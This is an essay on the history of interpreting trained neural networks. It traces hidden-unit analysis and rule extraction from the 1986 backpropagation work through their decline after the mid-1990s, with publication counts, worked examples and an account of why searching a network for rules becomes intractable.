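# Why research on interpreting trained neural networks declined in the late 1990s and 2000s

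## What researchers looked for inside trained networks before the decline

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. A programmer writes a learning procedure that sets the weights from examples, so a network can do a job well while the person who trained it has little idea how. Between about 1986 and the mid-1990s, researchers in psychology, computer science, engineering and medicine regularly studied how small trained networks worked by examining weights and units one at a time and deriving rules that described what a network did. During the late 1990s and the 2000s, this work declined in machine learning and in cognitive science, the study of the mind as an information-processing system. After 2009, researchers in deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, took up similar questions, sometimes without knowing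 the earlier answers.

Early researchers had no shared name for their attempts to work out what a trained network's hidden units or weights represent or compute. Such attempts can be called *hidden-unit analysis*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of current methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count several of these studies as part of the history of interpretability, but they add that the early work did not establish it as a separate field.

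### Layers, hidden units and backpropagation

Most of these networks had layers. Input units at the bottom hold the data, for instance a patient's symptoms, and output units at the top hold the answer. One or more layers lie between them. Each unit $j$ takes the activity $y_i$ of every unit that feeds it, multiplies it by the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection, and adds up the results together with a constant of its own, the bias $b_j$:

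$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i + b_j$$

It then converts this total into a number between 0 and 1, usually with $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$. A large positive total puts the unit close to 1 ("on"), and a large negative one puts it close to 0 ("off").

Hidden units are the units between a network's inputs and outputs. The data determine the inputs, and the person training the network specifies the desired outputs, but the task doesn't specify what a hidden unit should do. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) contrasted hidden units with the intermediate units in the perceptron, an earlier type of network. The perceptron's intermediate units didn't learn to represent anything because a person set their input connections by hand. With true hidden units, the learning procedure has to determine "what these units should represent".

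The procedure in the letter is backpropagation, of which David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants. Training begins with small random weights. The network receives an example, and activity passes upward until the output units have values. The procedure compares each output $y$ with the desired value $d$ and computes the total error over all outputs and all examples, $E = \frac{1}{2}\sum (y-d)^2$. Then it works backwards. For an output unit, the effect of its activity on the error is simply $y-d$. A hidden unit has no desired value to compare with, so the procedure derives its effect from the units above it. It takes every unit $k$ that hidden unit $j$ feeds, finds how much the error changes with that unit's total input, multiplies by the connecting weight, and sums:

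$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j} = \sum_k w_{kj}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_k}$$

Repeating this layer by layer shows how the error depends on every weight, and the procedure then changes each weight slightly to lower the error. After many passes through the examples, the hidden units respond to features of the task that help produce the right answers, but nothing in the network labels those features.

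A unit in a network may not represent a single concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways of coding concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps code many concepts. They favoured distributed representations because new information about one concept generalises to similar ones. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also makes the network more likely to output that gorillas like them. With a local representation, a designer has to add an extra process to get the same effect.

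Distributed codes are harder to read than local ones. Whoever builds a network with local units knows what each unit stands for. In a distributed code, every connection helps to store many patterns, so no one can point to the place where the network keeps a particular fact. A hidden unit that is on for chimpanzees is probably also on for gorillas and a dozen other animals, and only the combination of active units distinguishes chimpanzees. Craven (1996), in the doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, described the same difficulty from the user's side. Many units and connections match none of the terms used to describe the problem, and inspection seldom reveals which inputs matter, let alone how they interact.

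### A network that researchers could read completely

Sometimes a network came out clean anyway. One of the two examples in the *Nature* letter is a network that looks at a row of six input units, each on or off, and reports whether the row is symmetrical about its midpoint. Direct connections from input to output cannot do this, because a single input, taken alone, is no evidence either way. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave the network two hidden units and one output unit, and trained it with 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. It ended up with these weights:

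| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Weight to hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Weights at mirror positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the symmetrical row 110011 gives hidden unit A a total input of 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0. Hidden unit B's total is also zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off when their total input is zero. The output unit has a positive bias of 6.4, so it turns on when both hidden units are off, which indicates that the row is symmetrical.

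Cancellation alone would not be enough, because if the three weights on the left were all +1 and the three on the right all −1, the row 100010 would sum to zero too, and the network would wrongly accept it. The learned weights have sizes of 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, very nearly in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a three-digit binary number. Each of the eight possible left halves therefore produces a different sum, which only its mirror image on the right can cancel. The row 100010 gives hidden unit A a total of 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8, which turns A on. The connection from A to the output has a weight of −8.8, which outweighs the bias of 6.4 and switches the output off.

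Hidden unit B responds to the reversed cases. The row 010001 gives A a total of −17.8, which leaves A off. B has the same weights with opposite signs, so it receives +17.8 and turns on. Every asymmetrical row switches on one of the two units.

This explanation covers all 64 inputs and gives the purpose of every weight, and anyone can check it by hand. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the 1986 letter arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the present-day effort to reverse-engineer networks, and says that the letter labels the rule behind each unit and weight. That is true of the symmetry network but less true of the letter's other example, a network of 90 units that stored the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian.

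Rumelhart and colleagues trained the family-tree network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. They then examined the six hidden units that encoded the person given as input. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The input had a separate unit for each person and didn't make any of these features explicit, so the network had learned them in training. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only useful ones stayed large. They named the roles of three of the six units and didn't explain the twelve units in the network's central layer, though a four-page letter left little room to do so. They had fully interpreted the nine-unit symmetry network, but they interpreted only part of this one, which had ninety units.

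### Who wanted to know, and why

The psychologists' interest came from connectionism, the programme in cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple units that learn. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton opened *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by asking what makes people smarter than machines, given that people are neither quicker nor more precise. They pointed to things people do far better, such as recognising objects in natural scenes and understanding language. A network that learned such a skill might show how a mind could do it, if researchers could work out what the network was doing. Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, for example, used a simple recurrent network, which carries its hidden state over from one word to the next. Barez and colleagues recount that he followed the path of that state while the network processed a sentence.

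Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the inventors of backpropagation as hunting for a plausible computational model of the human brain. This needs a qualification, because Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure, in its current form, was not a plausible model of how brains learn. What they thought worth pursuing was the internal representations that it produced. On that view the scientific interest of a trained network lay largely in its hidden units, and a psychologist who left them unread had little to report beyond the fact that the network performed the task. (Critics doubted that such networks amounted to theories of the mind even when someone had read them.)

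Engineers and doctors had a more practical worry, that a network could perform well in tests for the wrong reasons. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee by learning from a human driver. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the system drove well until the vehicle came to a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. The network failed at the bridge because it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell where the road went, which scores from ordinary roads would not have revealed.

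In medicine, a network could do better than expected for reasons nobody had taught it. Baxt (1990), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, trained a network to diagnose heart attacks on half of a group of patients and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. Among patients whose electrocardiograms did not show the damage, it still identified 80% of the heart attacks, which Baxt considered substantially better than any result reported for physicians. Four years later, Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, found that some of the network's decisions rested on clinical associations that differed from accepted teaching. A doctor would want to know whether such an association was a medical discovery or a quirk of one hospital's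 records.

Pomerleau found the role of the grass by testing the system's responses to many visual stimuli. Baxt compared the patterns of symptoms in which the same variable had very different effects on the diagnosis. Neither finding depended on reading hidden units. People who need reasons to trust a network can often get them by testing it from outside, so the demand for explanations did not necessarily create a demand for hidden-unit analysis.

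Data analysts were interested in trained networks mainly as a way to learn about the data. Craven tied this interest to the growing field of data mining, because a learning system may find a relationship whose importance no one had recognised, and people can examine that discovery if they can read what the system learned. Towell and Shavlik built a project around this idea in 1991. They wrote existing beliefs about a problem as rules, which could be incomplete or partly wrong, and used them as a network's starting point. They trained the network on classified examples and then turned it back into rules, a step called rule extraction. Comparing the extracted rules with the original ones shows how the examples corrected the initial beliefs.

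Craven addressed the objection that anyone who wanted readable knowledge could use methods that learn rules or decision trees directly. Citing several experimental comparisons, Craven answered that networks predict better on some problems. There were also tasks, such as predicting sequences, for which few if any rule-learning programs could represent what a recurrent network could. This answer is sound, but it makes the case for interpreting networks depend on their keeping an advantage over the alternatives.

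The three motives overlapped. Towell and Shavlik also raised the engineers' concern that it is hard to be confident in a network without an explanation of its decisions, and Craven's thesis lists both trust and discovery. The psychologists had less in common with the other two groups, since they wanted to learn about people and had no product to certify.

All of them worked on networks that look tiny today, typically with tens to a few hundred units, and they usually built a new one for each study. Mueller and colleagues contrast this with the period after 2012, when researchers began to study a shared set of large trained models. Some earlier researchers did get networks from colleagues as a favour. Craven, for example, thanks Andreas Weigend for one that predicted exchange rates, and Bob Crites and Andy Barto for one that controlled elevators. The networks were small enough that interpreting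 one in full was conceivable, but the result was of limited use to the next researcher, who had a different network trained on a different task. Baron observed in the survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that the early studies of internal representations had proved interesting but were specific to their domains, and that researchers turned to rules in search of something more general.

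Researchers still saw a need to explain trained networks just before the decline. In December 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle wrote in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that it was becoming "increasingly apparent" that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. A change of fashion in psychology could explain why psychologists left, but it was unlikely to stop cardiologists from wanting reasons or analysts from wanting rules. It therefore doesn't explain why work with three separate sources of demand lost momentum within roughly the same decade.

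## How far the work declined, and where it continued

Research on interpreting trained networks declined, but later and less completely than "late 1990s" suggests. The clearest publication record is for rule extraction. Papers on it disappeared from the leading machine learning venues after 1995, but researchers kept publishing new methods at about the same rate until around 2002. Over the next decade, the number of new methods fell by nearly two-thirds, and most of them no longer described individual hidden units. These three changes may have had different causes.

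### The peak in the mid-1990s

The main conference on neural networks and machine learning was NIPS, now called NeurIPS. Its 1994 proceedings contain at least two papers on rule extraction. One of them, Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, describes a method that searches a network one unit at a time for *m-of-n rules*, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions are true. Suppose three inputs, each 0 or 1, feed a unit through equal weights p, and the unit's bias is −1.5p. With one active input, the total is −0.5p and the unit stays off. With two, the total is +0.5p and the unit turns on, so it follows the rule "at least 2 of 3". Alexander and Mozer called an idealised set of weights like this a template. Their program compared a unit's real weights with a series of templates, scaling each to fit as closely as possible, and took the nearest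 one as the unit's rule.

One test used an artificial puzzle about figures with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour. The right answer is "yes" when exactly two of the six attributes have a particular value. The trained network had two hidden units. According to the extracted rules, one unit turned on when at least two attributes had that value, and the other when at least three did. The output was "yes" when the first unit was on and the second was off. These rules classified all 432 test cases correctly, and they explained clearly what each hidden unit did.

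The method also worked well on some real data. From the voting records of members of Congress, the extracted rules identified the party correctly in 95.9% of test cases, and the network did so in 95.7%. The method worked less well on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The rules were right in 87.6% of those cases and the network in 94.2%, so the rules left out some of what the network had learned.

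In the other 1994 paper, Thrun gave each unit a range of possible activity and narrowed these ranges until they were consistent with one another. A program could then check a proposed rule against the whole network. A year later, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described a method that queried a network and built a decision tree from its outputs, without looking at the hidden units.

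Rule extraction also had its own workshops in 1996, one at NIPS in December and another at AISB'96, a British conference. NIPS had covered the subject before, as John Lazzaro's call for papers and workshops for NIPS 1996 listed it among some thirty past workshop topics. In May 1996 a group at Queensland University of Technology announced five reports on extraction in one mailing-list message, *Papers on Rule-Extraction from trained ANN* (1996). One of the abstracts described extraction from feedforward networks, in which activity runs only from input to output, as a topic "gaining increasing interest". The researchers were not neutral, but they evidently did not think their field was dying.

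Three of that group had written *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, the 1995 survey that found a growing need for explanation. The survey stayed in use for a long time and had received 966 citations by April 2024.

Rule extraction was an established topic at NIPS, but a minor one even at its peak. The proceedings from 1991 to 1995 contain six known papers on it, with no more than two in any year. It could therefore disappear from the programme without most attendees noticing.

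### A count of the papers

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) compiled the best available list of extraction methods in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They searched the major academic databases and earlier surveys for papers from any year that introduced and tested a method. They found 89 such papers and concluded that the field had declined after the 1990s, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen.

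They sorted the methods by how much each one uses the network's internals, following categories from the 1995 survey. *Decompositional* extraction describes each hidden and output unit separately and combines the descriptions, as Alexander and Mozer did. *Pedagogical* extraction treats the network as a black box and learns from its outputs, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1995. *Eclectic* methods, which fall in between, use the weights or the hidden units, but their rules connect inputs directly to outputs.

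The review's tables and bibliography identify 88 of the 89 papers, which the table below groups by year of publication. It counts a paper that offers several methods only once, under the heading that involves the closest look inside the network.

| Years | Papers | Decompositional | Eclectic | Pedagogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1993–1997 | 24 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| 1998–2002 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
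| 2003–2007 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2008–2012 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2013–2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016–2021 | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The number of papers on the list fell after 2002, from 42 between 1993 and 2002 to 15 in the next ten years. The yearly count was highest in 1993, at seven, and showed no decline from 1995 to 2001, when it was 3, 5, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 4. Mueller and colleagues date the change similarly, writing that rule extraction remained popular through the 1990s and early 2000s, then gave way to visualisation because larger networks produced too many rules for anyone to follow.

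The count has several weaknesses. El Mekkaoui and colleagues left out papers that only apply an existing method, so part of the fall after 2002 may mean that researchers had moved from inventing methods to using them. They also left out recurrent networks and fuzzy rules, which use vague terms such as "high". They added papers from seven earlier surveys, three of which date from 1995 to 1998, so the count probably covers the 1990s better than the 2000s. The numbers are also small enough that one productive laboratory could change the trend.

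The list omits some papers that fall within its scope. It leaves out Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (NIPS, 1991) and a method for m-of-n rules that Rudy Setiono published in 2000. It also leaves out two papers in the journal *Neural Computation* that cite Andrews and colleagues, one by Rabuñal and colleagues (2004) and one by Holena (2006). (The same journal published a review of extraction from recurrent networks in 2005, which was outside the list's scope.) Adding the three later papers to the table raises the count for 1998–2002 from 18 to 19 and the count for 2003–2007 from 7 to 9. The count still drops after 2002, but measuring the drop exactly would take a fuller search.

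The table also cannot show when psychologists stopped examining hidden units, because it leaves out studies like Elman's, which produced no rules. A count of titles in the main journals and conferences over many years would help. ML Anthology's *NeCo 2000*, an online index, lists 115 papers that *Neural Computation* published in 2000. Only one title, "Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network", by Tony Plate and colleagues, is plainly about interpreting a trained network. Without the same figure for an earlier year, such as 1992, this isn't evidence of a decline. The six NIPS papers can't establish a decline at NIPS either, because they are just the ones that happen to be known. A sound comparison would require checking every NIPS title before and after 1997.

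### Where the work went

The change of venue is easier to establish than the change in numbers. Eight of the 25 papers on the list from 1995 or earlier appeared at NIPS, at the International Conference on Machine Learning or in the journal *Machine Learning*. None of the next 41, from 1996 to 2012, did. So extraction papers stopped appearing in machine learning's main venues about seven years before their number fell. This doesn't prove that reviewers had tired of extraction in particular, since it was becoming harder to publish neural network papers of any kind at NIPS in those years.

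Between 1996 and 2002, many papers on interpreting trained networks appeared in respectable venues run by and for neural network researchers, such as *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, *Neural Networks* and the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). Others appeared in journals on data and knowledge engineering, and one in *Artificial Intelligence*. The shift toward applied venues is clearer after 2002. Of the 15 papers from 2003 to 2012, six were in journals of operations research or applied computing, including *Expert Systems with Applications* and the *European Journal of Operational Research*.

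IJCNN 2000, held in Como in July, gives a fair idea of how the subject stood among neural network researchers at the time. The subject had its own session but depended on a small circle of people. The dblp bibliography lists five papers in the special session, "From Subsymbolic Neural Network Representations to Symbols". One proposed a general framework for extracting symbols and rules, and another, by Ron Sun, extracted plans from systems that learn by trial and error. The physicist John Taylor co-authored three of the five.

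The same conference held a panel on whether connectionism permits anyone to read rules from a network. Asim Roy's *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000* (2000) sets out his challenge to the theory. On the usual view, a person who states a rule must be reading it from networks in the brain. Roy argued that connectionism has no mechanism for this, because nothing inside a connectionist model can inspect its weights. By his argument, a rule-extraction program does something the theory doesn't allow.

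The argument applies to psychologists who offered extraction as a model of how people come to state their own rules, as several panellists conceded. It does not apply to engineers, who are not part of the network and can inspect any weight, and Roy accepted that extraction procedures worked. Taylor and Paul Werbos doubted that the brain has any mechanism for reading out its own connections. Noel Sharkey added that no one had resolved whether symbolic rules really exist in connectionist networks.

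The panellists' accounts of their own work fit the pattern of the publications. Sharkey's laboratory extracted rules to specify the behaviour of physical systems, such as engines, that are hard to specify in other ways. Sharkey said the motive for such work was partly psychological but mainly related to computing and engineering. Lee Giles said that most recent research on rules was in data mining, and expected future work to concern support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier that had no learned hidden units to interpret.

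The continuity is clearest in the career of Setiono, who was an author of 11 of the 38 papers on the list from 1995 to 2008. Those papers appeared at a database conference, in *Neural Computation* and in operations research journals, among other places. Setiono's m-of-n method of 2000, MofN3, took up the rules that Towell, Shavlik, Alexander and Mozer had worked on in the early 1990s. As Duch explains in *Understanding the data*, an undated tutorial, MofN3 needs inputs that are either on or off, and it adds a penalty during training so that unnecessary connections can be cut. With fewer connections, there are fewer conditions to consider for each unit, so the rules are shorter. In 2010, *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* still presented MofN3 as background to a new method, together with Thrun's method and several others from the 1990s. People in this line of work knew the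 earlier research, so any break in continuity was between them and the rest of machine learning.

That more than a quarter of the papers over 14 years share one author also says something about how thin the field was.

Banks had a clear use for readable rules because a lender may have to justify refusing a loan. Baesens and colleagues applied rule extraction to credit scoring in 2003, and in 2008 Setiono, Baesens and Mues published a method for data that mix categories with continuous numbers. It prunes the network, including its inputs, and then extracts rules using a decision tree. El Mekkaoui and colleagues excluded applications, so their list contains the 2008 paper but not the 2003 one. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such applications there were.

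Ecologists were less interested in extracting rules from a trained network than in finding which variables mattered, such as which features of a habitat a prediction depended on. Olden and Jackson in 2002, and Gevrey and colleagues in 2003, wrote about ways to measure how much each input contributes to a network's answers. Baba, Enbutu and Yoda had already proposed one such measure in 1990, the "causal index", which El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the results. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units with weights of 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights of 3 and 4. The index is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, so on balance the input raises the output.

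Such an index uses every weight in the network but does not describe the hidden units individually. In the example, one hidden unit carries a positive influence and the other a negative one, and the two may respond to different circumstances. The index measures only the net influence. That may be enough for an ecologist who wants to rank variables, but it does not show what either hidden unit represents.

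### From hidden units to inputs and outputs

The table shows the same change of aim. Decompositional papers made up 17 of the 24 from 1993 to 1997, 10 of the 18 from 1998 to 2002, and 4 of the 15 from 2003 to 2012. Their share fell from nearly two-thirds in the first ten years to about a quarter in the next ten. The counts are too small for the exact shares to mean much, but chance or a few missing papers are unlikely to explain so large a fall. Black-box methods did exist from the start; Saito and Nakano, for example, published one in 1988.

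Other methods continued alongside black-box ones, at least at first. Seven of the 15 papers from 2003 to 2012 were eclectic, and four of those seven used much the same method. A program wrote the trained network as one long formula, with its weights fixed, and searched for the input values that gave the highest output for a chosen class. The search procedures imitated ant colonies or immune systems. Those input values then became the conditions of a rule. The program had to read every weight to build the formula, so it did use the network's internals, but it didn't determine what any hidden unit did.

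When a black-box classifier works well but someone needs rules, Duch's tutorial recommends using the classifier as an oracle, a source of answers from which another program can learn. This advice applies to any classifier. Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen's 2006 survey of the field, *Using Rule Extraction to Improve the Comprehensibility of Predictive Models*, does not mention neural networks in its title.

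Some researchers returned to looking inside networks. Mueller and colleagues mention Tzeng and Ma's 2005 visualisations of a network's inputs and outputs, and Erhan and colleagues' 2009 interactive visualisations of its internal activity. These visualisations were for people to interpret, and came from outside the rule-extraction tradition. Within that tradition, unit-by-unit description never regained its old position. The number of papers recovered strongly after 2015, but only five of the 22 from 2016 to 2021 were decompositional, and half were pedagogical.

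## Why searching a network for rules becomes intractable

One technical explanation for the retreat from hidden units is that the number of candidate rules in a network grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Beyond a few dozen inputs, no computer can try them all. Researchers had been working around this problem since at least 1988, well before the number of new methods peaked, and by 1994 they had good shortcuts for a single unit. They had no comparable shortcut for many units working together, and they often found too many rules to read.

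Rule extraction can produce symbolic rules, a decision tree or an automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols). Craven points out that a rule describes the combined behavior of the network and some method for turning its numerical output into an answer, such as "yes" when the output exceeds 0.5.

Decompositional methods analyze a network unit by unit, while pedagogical methods use only its outputs, but the distinction isn't sharp. Thrun's interval method uses every weight, yet *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) lists it as pedagogical, presumably because its rules mention only inputs and outputs. Zhou also describes a fourth category, "compositional", which Tickle and colleagues added in 1998, mainly for methods that extract automata from recurrent networks.

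### Three rules for one unit

Craven explains the task with a single unit that has five inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The unit turns on when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

Three rules cover every case in which this happens:

- $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are on.
- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, and $x_5$ is off.
- $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on, and $x_5$ is off.

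These are conjunctive rules, which join their conditions with "and". Such a rule is valid if the unit turns on whenever the conditions hold, whatever the other inputs do. Under the first rule, the total is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, and $x_5$ can lower this by at most 4, to 1. Under the second, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the unspecified inputs, $x_3$ and $x_4$, can only increase it. The third is valid for the same reason as the second, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ have equal weights.

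The rules are also maximally general, meaning that removing any condition from a rule makes it fail. If the second rule no longer requires $x_5$ to be off, the total can fall to 1 − 4 = −3. Without the condition on $x_2$, it can fall to 6 − 9 = −3, and without the one on $x_1$, to 4 − 9 = −5. If the first rule drops $x_2$ or $x_3$, the total can fall to −3 when $x_5$ is on. If it drops $x_1$, the total is at most −1 whenever $x_1$ is off.

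Each of these checks requires one sum, with every open input set to its least favourable value. A computer can do this almost instantly, even for a unit with thousands of inputs. The difficult part is deciding which rules to check.

### Counting the candidates

A conjunctive rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. With $n$ inputs there are $3^n$ possible rules, or 243 for Craven's five-input unit. With 57 inputs there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷, and a program that tested a million rules a second would need some 50 trillion years to test them all. Some real problems had even more inputs. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik used 228 inputs to represent stretches of DNA 57 letters long, with four on-off inputs for each letter.

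For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce the number of rules to search. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards "on", so a rule for "on" never has to require that input to be off. Each input is therefore either left out of the rule or required to have the one value that helps, which gives $2^n$ possible rules for $n$ inputs. This shortcut fails for a whole network, because an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Being able to use it is the main computational advantage of decompositional methods, which extract rules from one unit at a time.

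Ordering the inputs by the size of their weights also reduces the search. In Craven's unit, $x_1$ has the largest weight, so once a program finds that $x_1$ alone is not enough, it can skip every other rule with one condition. Craven reports that, according to Sethi and Yoo's 1994 analysis, the number of rules to examine still grows in proportion to $2^n\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ with this ordering. For 57 inputs, the ordering removes about nine-tenths of the 1.4 × 10¹⁷ rules.

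Saito and Nakano took a blunter approach in 1988 and limited the number of conditions in a rule. With at most $k$ conditions, the number of candidates is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}2^i$$

because there are $\binom{n}{i}$ ways to choose $i$ inputs and $2^i$ ways to set them on or off. For 57 inputs and three conditions, this comes to 1 + 114 + 6,384 + 234,080 = 240,579.

| Rules considered, for 57 inputs | Number |
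|---|---|
| All conjunctive rules | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| All, when each input can push only one way | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| At most 10 conditions | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| At most 3 conditions | 240,579 |
| At most 3 conditions, each input pushing one way | 30,914 |

Limiting the number of conditions in a rule makes the search easy but misses every longer rule. A limit of two would find nothing in Craven's unit, whose rules all have three conditions. A worse case is a unit with 57 equal positive weights that turns on when at least 29 inputs are on. It has no valid rule with fewer than 29 conditions, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ rules of exactly that length. A faster search would not help, because the full list of rules would be too long to store or read. Towell and Shavlik also objected that a limit suited to one problem may be wrong for the next.

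Saito and Nakano applied their search to whole networks and tested each candidate rule by running the network twice. They first turned on only the inputs that the rule required to be on, then also turned on the inputs that it required to be off. If the network's output changed from "yes" to "no", they accepted the rule. Craven shows that this test can accept incorrect rules. For example, if the true rule requires $x_1$ to be on and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ to be off, but the program allows only two "off" conditions, it may accept a rule that omits $x_4$ and is wrong whenever $x_4$ is on. Saito and Nakano also skipped any combination of conditions that never occurred in the training data. This saved time but left out unfamiliar cases, in which a network is most likely to behave in ways its users don't expect.

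### Rules that count conditions

Craven's three rules all require $x_1$ to be on, and each adds two of the same three conditions: $x_2$ on, $x_3$ on and $x_5$ off. A single rule can replace all three by requiring $x_1$ to be on and at least 2 of those 3 conditions to hold. The second requirement is an m-of-n rule. One m-of-n rule, "at least 29 of 57", can also replace the 1.5 × 10¹⁶ conjunctive rules for the unit with 57 equal weights.

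Towell and Shavlik built their method, MofN, on this idea. It groups a unit's connections by weight, sets each weight to its group's average, and deletes groups that never affect whether the unit turns on. Then it retrains the biases to correct for these changes, writes each unit as a rule, and simplifies the rule if possible. In their illustration, a unit has four connections with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. If the unit turns on when its input exceeds 11, one heavy connection and all four light ones are not enough, since they give only 10.5, but two heavy ones give 12.2. The light connections therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

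Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with SUBSET, a program they wrote to stand in for earlier methods. SUBSET searched for conjunctive rules and stopped after a set number. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of connections to a unit, while MofN's grows roughly as the cube of that number. On two DNA problems, SUBSET produced 322 and 364 rules. MofN produced fewer rules than the 14 and 21 textbook rules that Towell and Shavlik had used to set up the networks. MofN also had higher *fidelity*, the share of cases on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples, its fidelity was 99% and 93%, compared with about 87% for SUBSET on both problems.

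Those averages don't show how poorly the rules could match the network's mistakes. In the problem where MofN's fidelity was 93%, its rules gave the network's answer in 95% of the cases the network got right, but in only 31% of those it got wrong. The rules would therefore have been little help to someone who wanted to know why the network made mistakes.

MofN also depended on the network's starting weights. Towell and Shavlik set them from existing rules, so the weights were already in groups before training and mostly stayed that way. An ordinary network starts with random weights, and Craven and Shavlik had to change the training procedure to make them cluster. Some of the results were hard to call rules. Alexander and Mozer reproduced one that added up seven groups of DNA positions, with weights from 5.0 to −3.1, and doubted that it was completely symbolic.

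Alexander and Mozer's template method shows that by 1994, finding a good rule for one unit was no longer the bottleneck. A unit with $k$ inputs has $2k \cdot 3^{k-1}$ possible m-of-n rules, which is more than 46 billion when $k$ is 20, but they needed to compare only 110 of them with the unit's weights. When "off" is coded as −1 instead of 0, the best candidate for any given $m$ and $n$ uses the $n$ inputs with the largest weights, and the sign of each weight determines whether that input should be on or off.

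### Units that are neither on nor off

Nearly all decompositional methods for ordinary networks treat a hidden unit as either on or off. Suppose two hidden units feed an output unit through weights of 4, and the output unit's bias is −5. If both hidden units are fully on, the total is 3 and the output turns on, so the extracted rule is "on when both hidden units are on". If an input instead brings each hidden unit to 0.6, both round to on, and under the rule the output should be on. But the true total is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, so the output stays off. With more layers, such errors can build up.

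Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption that units are either on or off fairly harmless, because a small change to the function that computes a unit's activity makes the unit behave almost like a switch. Craven disagreed, because hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values. Output units may too when a network chooses among several classes by picking the most active output.

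Several researchers therefore trained networks to have units that were easy to translate into rules. Blasig pushed the weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and the biases towards odd multiples of 3. For example, a unit with three weights of 6 and a bias of −9 turns on when at least two of its inputs are on. McMillan and colleagues adjusted the weights during training to match templates. Setiono and Liu replaced each hidden unit's range of activity with a few fixed levels, then retrained the network. Craven objected, rightly it seems, that a network trained under such constraints may learn something different from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts better, its users still have no explanation of it.

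Even a hidden unit that is always fully on or off may not mean anything by itself. Citing Weigend, Craven notes that trained networks often spread a few features over a larger number of hidden units. With such a distributed representation, a program can describe every unit correctly without describing any of the features, and a faster computer doesn't solve this problem.

### Proving a rule for the whole network

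The alternative was to prove rules about the network as a whole without describing its hidden units. Gallant's program fixes the inputs that a rule mentions, lets the others take any value, and works upward from the inputs to find the lowest and highest activity each unit could have. If the output's lowest possible activity is above the threshold for "yes", the rule is valid.

Gallant's method accepts only valid rules, but it misses some because it treats hidden units as independent. For example, a network might have one hidden unit that is on when an input is on, another that is on when the same input is off, and an output that is on when at least one of these units is on. The output is therefore always on. But if the input is left unspecified, the method allows for the impossible case where both hidden units are off, so it can't conclude that the output is always on.

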